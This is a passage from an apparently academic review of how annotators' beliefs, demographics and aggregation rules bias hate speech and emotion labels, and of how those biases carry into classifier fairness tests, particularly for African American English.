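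The choice of question made a bigger difference than either kind of information. In 42.5% of the control group's judgments, workers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone, but in only 26.9% did they say that it offended them. Two teams that each asked one of these questions could therefore get very different shares of offensive AAE tweets from the same workers and tweets.

### What annotators believe

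Two annotators with the same information can still disagree because they hold different beliefs about race, speech or swearing. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured such beliefs in two studies of Americans. In the first, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swear words, with no overlap.

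Participants also answered questions on seven attitudes: support for free speech even when it is offensive, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, language purism (the belief that there is one correct way to use English), empathy and altruism. The scale for racist beliefs covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The table shows how some of these attitudes, and political leaning, correlate with ratings of how racist a post was.

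| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist and AAE posts as more racist. Both shifts would bias a fairness test against Black users, because a classifier would score well by leaving up anti-Black posts and removing harmless AAE ones.

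However, the two shifts differ greatly in size. Racist beliefs share about a third of their variation (the squared correlation) with ratings of anti-Black posts, but less than 1% with ratings of AAE posts. None of the attitudes was significantly associated with how *offensive* people found the AAE posts. The researchers also expected White annotators to rate those posts as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Black annotators did rate anti-Black posts as slightly but significantly more offensive, averaging 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.59 for White annotators.

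The first study used only five posts of each kind, so the second used 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, although the association was weaker. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the gap in racism ratings was more than twice as large for AAE posts that contained a reclaimed slur. Unlike in the first study, AAE posts could contain swearing. Conservatives and traditionalists in the first study had also found plain swearing more offensive, so some of the reaction to AAE in the second study may have been to swear words.

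These results make it doubtful that hiring Black annotators would by itself correct the labels on AAE. Race is a rough guide to whether someone knows the dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* mentions that Black people hold varied views of AAE and that many people who are not Black now use it online. The paper suggests recruiting AAE speakers, which is a more direct remedy.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings from different annotators. On anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they call this analysis a pilot.

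### From stereotypes to classifier errors

Beliefs about a group might affect individual ratings, the finished dataset and the classifier trained on it. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for this influence at all three stages in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*. They used a theory from social psychology that stereotypes of a group consist mainly of beliefs about how warm and how competent its members are.

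In the first stage, 857 American adults rated the competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals. They then judged 56 posts from the social network Gab that earlier annotators had disagreed on, seven about each group. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, participants labelled about 3% more of the posts about that group as hateful, and the odds that they disagreed with other participants fell by about a quarter. Davani and colleagues suggest that people are more alert to attacks on groups they respect.

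The second stage covered 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained annotators had labelled. The researchers had no measure of what these annotators thought of each group, so they measured stereotypes in language instead, using a model of which words tend to occur together in Wikipedia articles. They calculated how close the word for each group was to words for competence or warmth in that model. Annotators again agreed more on posts about groups stereotyped as competent, but this time a majority was less likely to label those posts as hate.

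Davani and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. The trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had stressed the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. The posts also differed, since the first study had the same number for every group, while the full dataset may contain more real hatred of groups with a poor image.

In the third stage, they trained three kinds of classifier, 100 times each, on random portions of the Gab data. All three produced more false positives for groups that were further from warmth and competence in the language model. One of them labelled every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" as hateful, but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". False negatives showed no consistent pattern across the classifiers.

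Davani and colleagues' results show that stereotypes, disagreement and classifier errors tend to concern the same groups, but they don't establish that the annotators' stereotypes caused the errors. If untrained annotators overlook attacks on groups they look down on, a classifier that learns from their labels should miss hate against those groups, not flag harmless mentions of them. The excess of false positives fits at least as well with what Dixon and colleagues found on Wikipedia, where a classifier had seen "gay" mostly in insults. Davani and colleagues also counted a classifier as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority label, so some of the errors they counted may be the annotators'.

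### How much demographics explain

If labels depend on who gives them, one remedy is to recruit annotators who mirror the population. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 262 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. Each person rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The comments came from a set of 1,500 that included many borderline cases.

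Pei and Jurgens found no significant differences by gender or education. Women's ratings were 0.02 points lower than men's (p = 0.29), which would hardly matter even if the difference were real. But Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Pei and Jurgens conclude that background matters and that developers should balance their annotator pools. Researchers can cite the study as evidence against a gap between men and women, but not against demographic differences in general.

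A later reanalysis, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), casts doubt on the other differences too. It points out that Pei and Jurgens's statistical model allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others. Suppose a group has eight annotators, and two of them rate nearly everything as harmless. Their 100 ratings pull down the group's average, and if the model treats each rating as separate evidence, the habits of two people look like a trait of the group.

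When Maurer and colleagues gave each annotator a personal baseline, no effect of race, age or gender alone remained in these data or in a second dataset of hate speech ratings. Some combined effects did remain. In Pei and Jurgens's data, for example, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. However, the method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and Maurer and colleagues call it quite conservative. A modest racial difference may still exist, but 262 people are too few to establish it with this method.

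Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help predict how a particular person will label a text. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity judgments by 5,002 annotators, with a separate component for each person. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they built another version with people assigned to groups at random. The real groups helped no more than the random ones. For men, the F1 was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

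This experiment did not include race, and it used general comments rather than texts about the annotators' own groups. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) added race and combined five datasets, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number.

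Demographics improved the predictions a little, and ID numbers improved them much more. The small gain from demographics came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Black man of a certain age and education, so the description worked like an ID number. For people who were not in the training data, adding demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge conflicting evidence from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, who found in 2023 that demographics predicted individual ratings better than IDs did.

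Other studies give more direct evidence that identity matters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), an analysis of texts on which annotators split into opposing camps, links the splits to annotators' ethnicity in every dataset it covers except one from Sap's team. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a collection of toxicity ratings, compares in-group annotators, who belong to the group that a text targets, with outsiders. Their ratings differed significantly. Outsiders rated content that targeted Asian people as less toxic than in-group annotators did, but rated content that targeted Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic.

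Much of the dispute disappears once predicting one person's rating is separated from testing a classifier for fairness. A group's average is of little use for predicting one member's rating if members vary widely, but the average alone can make a fairness test go wrong. Suppose 30% of outsiders and 20% of insiders would call a harmless post offensive. The best guess for any single annotator is "not offensive", so knowing their group doesn't improve the prediction. Yet if each such post gets one label, a dataset labeled by outsiders will have about 50% more false labels on these posts than one labeled by insiders. Both of Orlikowski's studies could therefore be right, and the choice of annotators could still bias a test.

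Averages over general texts can also hide differences on particular ones. Black and White annotators may show no average gap across a thousand ordinary comments even if they disagree about the forty that contain a reclaimed slur, and a test for dialect bias depends on those forty. But splitting annotators into insiders and outsiders is crude. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that it misses the varied views within a community. Two gay men may read the same word differently, so one gay man's label can't represent the views of all gay men.

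### Values, personal habits and unclear instructions

Maurer and colleagues used two larger datasets to look for what else, besides race, age and gender, explains disagreement between annotators. In one, with 4,309 annotators from several countries, they split the annotators at random into two groups with similar demographics and analysed each group separately. The importance a person gives to protecting vulnerable people, a moral value that psychologists call "care", had an effect on its own in both groups. Many other effects depended on the combination of annotator and text. For example, women may give higher toxicity ratings to posts with slurs about prostitution. Only about half of the effects appeared in both groups, so a team that matches its annotators to the population can still get somewhat different labels depending on which individuals it hires.

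In the second dataset, toxicity ratings were most reliably associated with annotators' answers about whether they were fine with seeing the comment and whether a site should remove it. Someone who wants a comment removed will naturally call it toxic, so these answers largely restate the rating and don't explain why one person objects to a comment that another accepts.

An annotator may also have misunderstood the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to recover the unwritten rules that people follow when they label. They inferred these rules from people's ratings rather than asking for their reasons, because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The ratings came from 123 people, who each rated the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Their task was to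 judge only the chatbot's replies.

A language model first checks each conversation for a fixed list of features, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". For each annotator, a program then searches for a short set of rules that reproduces that person's labels. A rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if it contains a false claim *and* the chatbot changes the subject. Finally, the researchers compare these rules with rules learned the same way from safety experts' labels.

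Some annotators had systematically marked a conversation as unsafe because the *user* wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot had answered safely. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow the task, which clearer instructions could fix. Other annotators objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark instead of rejecting it, or asked a friendly follow-up question about it. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the guidelines were unclear on this point, so the annotators' reading was reasonable too. Hate speech guidelines can be unclear in similar ways. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether quoting such language for educational purposes breaks it. Such a ban would also leave unclear how to treat the woman who spelled out the slur that a stranger had called her, so her post's label would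 depend on how each annotator interpreted the rule.

Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject, millennials were more likely than older annotators to call the reply unsafe. The researchers make no causal claim about such differences, and each set of rules is based on only 350 conversations. They had checked the method mainly on labels from language models, and simple rules matched 71% to 83% of those labels. A person may not have used the rule that fits their labels.

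The remedy for a disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If annotators misread the task, the team can retrain them and relabel the data. If the guidelines are vague, the team can decide the unclear cases and write the decisions down. If annotators understand both the text and the guidelines but still disagree about what is harmful, neither step helps, and someone has to choose whose judgment the test should use. For most existing test sets, it is too late to find out why annotators disagreed. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of the datasets it covers, more than half, give no demographic information about their annotators. Only three record annotators' political leanings.

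## How several ratings become one label

When annotators understand the text and the guidelines but disagree, a research team usually still records a single label. The rule for combining their ratings determines whose reading a classifier has to match, and two reasonable rules can give the same post opposite labels.

### One post and five annotators

Suppose a team asks five annotators to rate this invented post: "Funny how our whole street bought new locks the week the mosque opened." The scale runs from 0 (not hateful) to 4 (very hateful), and the team counts a rating of 2 or more as hateful. Three annotators give the post a 1. The other two, including the only Muslim on the panel, give it a 4.

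| Rule | Calculation | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 of 5 annotators rated it hateful | harmless |
| Average | (1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 2.2 | hateful |
| Soft label | share of annotators who chose each label | 40% hateful, 60% harmless |
| Target group's rating | the Muslim annotator gave it a 4 | hateful |
| Annotator-by-annotator model | a model predicts that 11 of the team's 20 annotators would rate it hateful | hateful |

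If a classifier flags the post, the tester records a false positive under majority vote and a true positive under three of the other rules. With a soft label, the tester could count 0.4 of a true positive and 0.6 of a false positive. Averaging accounts for how strongly people feel, but it assumes that everyone means the same thing by a 4.

Under all these rules, the label depends on who happens to be on the panel. If 40% of all potential annotators would call the post hateful, a majority of a random panel of five would still call it hateful 32% of the time. If 2% of potential annotators are Muslim, 90% of such panels would include no Muslims.

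### What voting does to a shared misreading

Majority voting corrects most random mistakes. If each of five annotators independently mislabels 5% of harmless posts, the majority is wrong about only 0.1% of them. But voting helps only when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each annotator independently mislabels one group's harmless slang 60% of the time and another group's 30% of the time. After a vote among five, the error rates are 68% and 16%, so the gap between the groups grows from 30 to 52 percentage points.

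Weighting annotators by their accuracy doesn't necessarily correct a bias that most of them share. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the true labels and each annotator's accuracy together, based on which annotators agree on which labels. If most annotators misread a slang term, one who reads it correctly is rated as inaccurate and gets less weight. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) instead adjusts the combined labels towards demographic parity, which could remove real differences between the groups along with label bias.

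Oesterling and colleagues looked at what majority voting discards in their safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Most demographic groups had rules that marked as unsafe some conversations the overall majority had called safe. The researchers suggest adding these rules to the majority's. Because the added rules can only make a conversation count as more unsafe, this would help people who recognise an attack that others miss, but not AAE speakers who recognise a post as harmless when others find it offensive.

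### Keeping every annotator's answer

Another option is to train a classifier on the individual ratings and take the majority vote over its predictions. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a classifier with a shared language model and a separate output for each annotator, so it predicts how everyone in the pool would label a new post. On the Gab posts that Davani later used to study stereotypes, it predicted the majority label better than a classifier trained on majority labels, with an F1 of 59.5 compared with 57.3.

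This may be because majority labels are inconsistent. Two posts can contain the same phrase and get opposite labels only because different people rated them. The spread of the predicted votes also tracked the real annotators' disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. The method did less well on emotion labels for Reddit comments, where some annotators had rated too few comments for the classifier to learn their habits.

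*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested both soft labels and separate outputs on HateXplain, in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about 950 of the 1,892 test posts. For 405 of these (42.6%), every worker chose either hate speech or offensive, so they disagreed only about how serious the post was.

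| | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels | Separate output for each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Neither method recovered the accuracy lost on disputed posts, and separate outputs lowered accuracy further. Separate outputs may have done better on Gab because there was more data per annotator. The 18 Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while the HateXplain classifier had 106 outputs, some trained on as few as 50 posts.

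Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can fix the problem and that teams should collect ratings differently, for example on a graded scale of harm. Their results don't fully support this, because accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. When three annotators split two to one, one chosen at random agrees with the majority only 67% of the time, so an accuracy of 58% is not far below human performance. Soft labels are meant to teach a classifier how divided people are, and accuracy doesn't measure whether it has learned this. The classifiers trained on soft labels or individual ratings became less confident in their wrong answers, which would help a platform decide which posts to send to a person.

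The words annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence that they were not just careless. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed at the hate/offensive boundary, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. They had apparently noticed the same things but drawn the line in different places. Some concentration of disagreement at this boundary is unsurprising, since "offensive" is the middle of the three categories. With only three annotators per post, Muhumuza and colleagues can't tell in any particular case whether the odd one out made a mistake.

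### Predicting how the target group would rate a text

A majority can outvote the only annotator from the group that a comment attacks. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to predict how offensive members of that group would find the comment. Their data had five ratings per comment, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), along with each annotator's demographics and answers to a short survey about life online. One model read a comment and a description of an annotator, and predicted that person's rating. A second model predicted which group the comment targeted, so the researchers could pick out the ratings of people in that group.

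Information about who was rating reduced the average error in predicting the target group's mean rating from 0.76 points to 0.59, and in predicting individual members' ratings from 0.89 to 0.73. This is useful, but an error of 0.59 can easily move a comment across a cut-off. The second model was also unreliable. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least some of the right groups for 81%. The groups it missed were most often racial groups.

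The study is weaker evidence on whether demographics predict ratings better than annotator ID numbers do, where it conflicts with Orlikowski's work. The dataset had no IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each unique set of answers and gave it to the model as text. With IDs and demographics, their model had an error of 0.80 in predicting individual ratings, compared with 0.61 for an earlier model by Gordon and colleagues on the same data, so it may have made poor use of the IDs. Race alone gave the same error as the text alone (0.88). Race did help when combined with two survey answers, on whether toxic posts are a problem and which social media the person used. Together the three predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographics, with an error of 0.79.

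If testers used such predictions as reference labels, the predicting model's mistakes would affect the test of the classifier. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find texts on which the target group probably disagrees with the majority, so that a team can collect more ratings from that group or send the text to a human moderator. They also warn against treating a group as having a single opinion, as happens under the target-group rule when one Muslim annotator's rating of 4 decides the label.

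### Separating the comment from the annotator

Some annotators give high ratings to almost everything, while others rarely do. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is designed to correct for this. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and recruited 11,143 American crowd workers to rate them. Workers answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and support for genocide. Every worker rated 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that many others also rated. These overlaps make it possible to compare how strict workers are, even when the rest of the comments they rated were different.

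To combine the answers, the researchers used item response theory, a family of statistical models that educators use to score exams marked by different examiners. Their model is

log[P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ.

The left side is the log of the odds that annotator j gives comment n a rating of k, rather than the next lower rating, on question i. The terms on the right are:

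- θₙ, how hateful the comment is. This is the score that the researchers want.
- δᵢ, how hard it is for a comment to get a high rating on the question. It is high for genocide, because few comments call for one.
- αⱼ, the annotator's "severity". Confusingly, a severe annotator in this sense is one who is hard to convince that a comment is hateful.
- τₖ, how hard it is to get from rating k − 1 to rating k.

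For a yes-or-no question with δ and τ both at zero and a comment with θ = 1, an annotator with α = 0 has log odds of 1 and says yes 73% of the time. An annotator with α = 2 has log odds of −1 and says yes 27% of the time. The model estimates all these quantities together, so two comments with the same average rating can get different scores if one had annotators who were less inclined to give high ratings. In the mosque example, if the three people who gave the post a 1 rarely give anything higher, the model raises the post's score to compensate.

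According to the *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, a score above 0.5 roughly corresponds to hate speech and one below −1 to counterspeech or support for a group. The scores had a reliability of 94%, so the model could consistently distinguish more hateful comments from less hateful ones. But Kennedy and colleagues stress that reliable ratings can still be biased. This matters here because more than 80% of the annotators were white, as Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues report in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022).

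### When strictness depends on the target

The model gives each annotator a single severity for all comments. Suppose an annotator is one unit harder to convince than average when a comment attacks Muslims, and one unit easier when it attacks Christians. If the annotator rates equal numbers of both, the severity estimate is near zero and the model corrects nothing. If most annotators share this habit, the model treats it as a property of the comments and scores attacks on Muslims too low.

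The team's quality checks can make this worse. The team removed some annotators, including those whose answers were much more erratic than the model predicted, leaving 8,472 people and 39,565 comments. This excludes people who click at random, but it can also exclude someone who is strict about one target and lenient about another, because their answers fit the model poorly too.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for such habits in the corpus. For 4,276 annotators, they estimated severity separately from comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people. For the median Black annotator, the odds of giving the next higher rating were 1.42 times as high for a comment targeting Black people as for an equally hateful one targeting white people. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97.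 The ratio varied widely within both groups, and for most individuals the difference was not statistically significant.

They then added a term to the model for each combination of annotator race and target race. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were all significantly more likely to give high ratings to comments that targeted their own group. Latino annotators were not, even though they gave plenty of ratings. Annotators' political views also mattered. Compared with conservatives, liberals were more inclined to give high ratings to comments targeting Black people than to those targeting white people.

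Another analysis of the same corpus seems at first to conflict with this finding. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, studied 44,813 ratings of comments that targeted people of colour and found that white annotators rated the comments very slightly *more* hateful on average. Annotators' race affected which kinds of wording went with high ratings, but this explained only 1.9% of the variation that remained after the model accounted for the text and the average difference between the races.

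The two analyses measure different things. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki put all annotators of colour in one group and all targets of colour in another, so an Asian annotator who rates an attack on Black people counts the same as a Black annotator who does. This dilutes any extra sensitivity annotators have to attacks on their own group. They also compare average ratings between groups, while Sachdeva and colleagues compare each annotator's severity on two kinds of comment. Both results are consistent with annotators mostly agreeing about what is hateful but differing modestly depending on the target. The statistical significance of the 2026 result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats ratings by the same person as independent, as Pei and Jurgens's did.

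Annotators can also differ for reasons unrelated to demographics. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people with similar backgrounds judge whether 3,000 Italian comments about immigration were racist. The number of comments they called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. Differences in strictness along a single scale could account for much of that range, but the best-fitting model divided the annotators into groups of six and four, each with its own ranking of the comments. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.60 and differed most on comments with political language. Correcting for strictness can't make these rankings match. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes using such clusters of like-minded annotators as a compromise between a single label and a separate model for each person.

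### One written rule or many opinions

Statistical models can describe how annotators differ, but a team still has to decide whether it wants them to differ. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a team should decide this before collecting ratings. The team can choose prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies the same written rule whatever they think of it, or descriptive annotation, in which people give their own opinions, as in a survey.

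They illustrated the difference with 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and three groups of 20 annotators. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

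Annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions, and they tended to disagree about the same tweets. A dataset whose annotators saw a one-paragraph definition may therefore mostly record opinions, even if its creators meant the annotators to apply a rule. Röttger and colleagues call such datasets an undesirable middle ground because they neither capture a clear range of views nor apply one view consistently.

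The case for prescriptive annotation is strongest when a platform has a policy to enforce. When annotators disagree, the team can treat it as a sign that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and correct the label or the rule. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. But detailed guidelines are hard to write and never cover every case, so annotators still rely partly on personal judgment. The guidelines may also ignore an affected community's view if nobody from that community helps to write them.

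Descriptive annotation is better for learning which texts divide people and whether users would accept a classifier's decisions. But measuring opinion reliably takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text, and the team can't easily tell an unusual opinion from a mistake. Reducing the answers to a majority label also throws away the information the team set out to collect.

What counts as label bias depends on this choice. Two annotators labelled a post hateful in which a woman reported that a stranger on the bus had called her a slur. They were wrong if a written rule allows people to quote slurs when they report abuse. If annotators make this mistake more often with one group's posts than with another's, the labels are biased. The rule itself may also be unfair, for example if it bans a reclaimed slur in every context. Labels that follow such a rule are unbiased records of the policy,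 so a classifier could pass the fairness test while enforcing an unfair policy.

If the team had asked for personal opinions instead, the two annotators would have made no mistake, provided they honestly found the post hateful. Any bias would come from the team's choice of annotators, or from presenting their answers as the opinion of people they don't represent. This is one reason Sachdeva and colleagues speak of annotator "sensitivity" rather than bias. But they reject sensitivities that reinforce white supremacy, and suggest training majority-group annotators to be as sensitive as members of the targeted groups. This requires a standard for whose reading should count, which goes beyond recording opinions.

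For a moderation classifier, a prescriptive test set is better for checking whether a platform enforces its policy equally, while descriptive ratings from the people affected are better for finding out whether they consider the policy fair. Anyone reporting a false positive rate based on descriptive labels also needs to specify whose opinions the labels reflect. The same classifier could have equal rates across author groups when the general public supplies the labels and unequal rates when Muslim users do, even if neither set of annotators made a mistake.

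## How emotion labels misread some groups more than others

Whether a post is hateful may depend only on a written rule or people's opinions, but how its author felt while writing it is a fact about the author. Researchers can ask the author, though they usually ask strangers instead.

Suppose a lonely man posts, "Third weekend in a row with just me and the dog." He names no feeling, and a reader who likes dogs may think he is content. An emotion label for this post could refer to what the author felt (loneliness), what the text expresses (arguably nothing) or what a reader perceives (contentment). A classifier that matches one of these perfectly can do badly on another. Labels from the author are called first-party labels, and labels from anyone else third-party labels. Third-party labels are biased if strangers misread one group's posts more often than another's.

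### How GoEmotions recorded emotion

Many emotion classifiers learn from third-party labels in a dataset called GoEmotions. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, labelled 58,009 English comments from the discussion site Reddit with 27 emotions or "neutral". Before labelling, they removed every comment that contained a word from their list of offensive and adult terms, but kept milder profanity because they considered it central to learning about negative emotions. They also read the comments that mentioned identities and removed those they judged offensive to a group. They then used a preliminary classifier to predict the emotion of each remaining comment, thinned out the most common emotions, and drew a random sample.

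The filter removed comments based on the words they contained, regardless of what the writer meant. If the list included reclaimed slurs, friendly uses of those words were removed along with hostile ones. In the remaining comments, the five words most closely associated with the "anger" label were "hate", "angry", "dare" and two forms of "fuck". A classifier trained on this data is likely to treat swearing as a sign of anger, so it could misread people who swear affectionately.

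Three annotators read each comment, and two more read it if the first three had no emotion in common. All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India. The instructions asked which emotions the writer had expressed, but the annotators saw nothing about the author or the forum, so their labels are readers' guesses. They chose "neutral" both for calm comments and for comments they weren't sure expressed any emotion, so a group whose emotions they found hard to recognize would look calmer than it was.

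At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Agreement can't rule out a misreading that the annotators share, and the disclaimer by Demszky and colleagues lists the annotators' common background as a possible source of bias. The team cites evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion along largely the same dimensions, but that evidence comes from tone of voice and is of little help in predicting whether the two groups would read American slang the same way.

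### Asking the authors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared strangers' emotion labels for social media posts with the writers' own. They recruited 123 American social media users, who submitted 729 of their posts from the past year and marked every emotion they believed each post expressed, using the GoEmotions categories. Three in-group annotators, who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, then labelled each post, as did three out-group annotators, who shared at most one of these traits, and five language models from 2023 and 2024.

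The researchers took a majority vote within each set of annotators and compared it with the author's labels. In the table, precision is the share of the annotators' labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotators also chose. F1 combines the two. All figures are averages over emotions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad categories |
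|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Out-group | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Even people of the same age, gender and race as the author missed most of the emotions the author had marked. Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only part of the misses, because agreement was still modest after the researchers merged the 28 categories into seven.

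The in-group advantage is small. When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, the average F1 was 0.30 for in-group annotators and 0.28 for out-group annotators. The gap looks much larger for the median post, where the in-group majority had an F1 of 0.29 and the out-group majority had an F1 of zero. A median of zero means that the out-group majority agreed with none of the author's labels on at least half of the posts. The median jumps when in-group annotators do slightly better and their share of such posts falls just below half. The study had too few authors in each group to tell which group's emotions annotators misread most.

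The language models did better because of their recall. They tended to mark more emotions per post than the people who wrote them did, but were no more precise than the in-group annotators. The models had more text to read in a newer comparison, for which *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, averaging 95 words, and had five strangers label each of 500 of them. By the average F1 per account, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 recognised negative emotions better than the strangers did (0.64 and 0.63 against 0.56) but positive ones worse (0.49 and 0.56 against 0.62). The second result depends on the measure, since Claude was slightly ahead on positive emotions when Sun and colleagues averaged over emotions instead. The models may also have had an advantage because another language model had helped to assemble the accounts from participants'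 answers.

Third-party labels diverge from self-reports in other settings too. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, outside annotators read some messages as neutral that participants had tagged as annoyed. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested speech models trained on observers' labels against speakers' own reports. The models predicted moderately well how positive a speaker felt (agreement of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect), but could not predict how calm or excited the speaker felt. Agreement on positivity rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers were talking about something personally significant.

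These studies show that strangers often misread emotions, but not that they misread some groups more than others. Two further studies compare groups directly.

### Anger in African American English

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested whether classifiers overpredict anger in AAE. They collected 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014 and scored each for its density of AAE features, such as the missing "is" in "She a nurse". They then sampled 875 tweets, about half of them dense in AAE features, and had annotators rate seven emotions in each as absent, slight or strong. The tweets with few or no AAE features represent General American English (GAE).

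Only the three African American annotators who speak African American English (AAE) provided reference labels for the AAE-dense tweets. The whole pool of twelve annotators, nine of whom do not speak AAE, labeled the other tweets. This design avoids a weakness of earlier tests, which could score a classifier as correct when it misread AAE in the same way as annotators who don't speak it.

The popular emotion classifier SpanEmo wrongly found anger in 60% of AAE tweets labelled as not angry, compared with 25% of such GAE tweets. Three other models, including a classifier trained on GoEmotions and the small general-purpose language model GPT-4o-mini, made fewer false positives overall, but their rates were still 2.3 to 2.8 times as high on AAE tweets as on GAE tweets. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in AAE tweets as in GAE tweets, although it rarely did so in either.

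Swearing seems to partly explain why emotion labels misread some groups more than others. Dorn and colleagues measured how strongly individual features of African American English (AAE) predicted each annotator's and each model's emotion ratings. The suffix "-ass" and the reclaimed n-word influenced the ratings of outsiders and models more than those of the AAE speakers.

### What the labelling design could contribute

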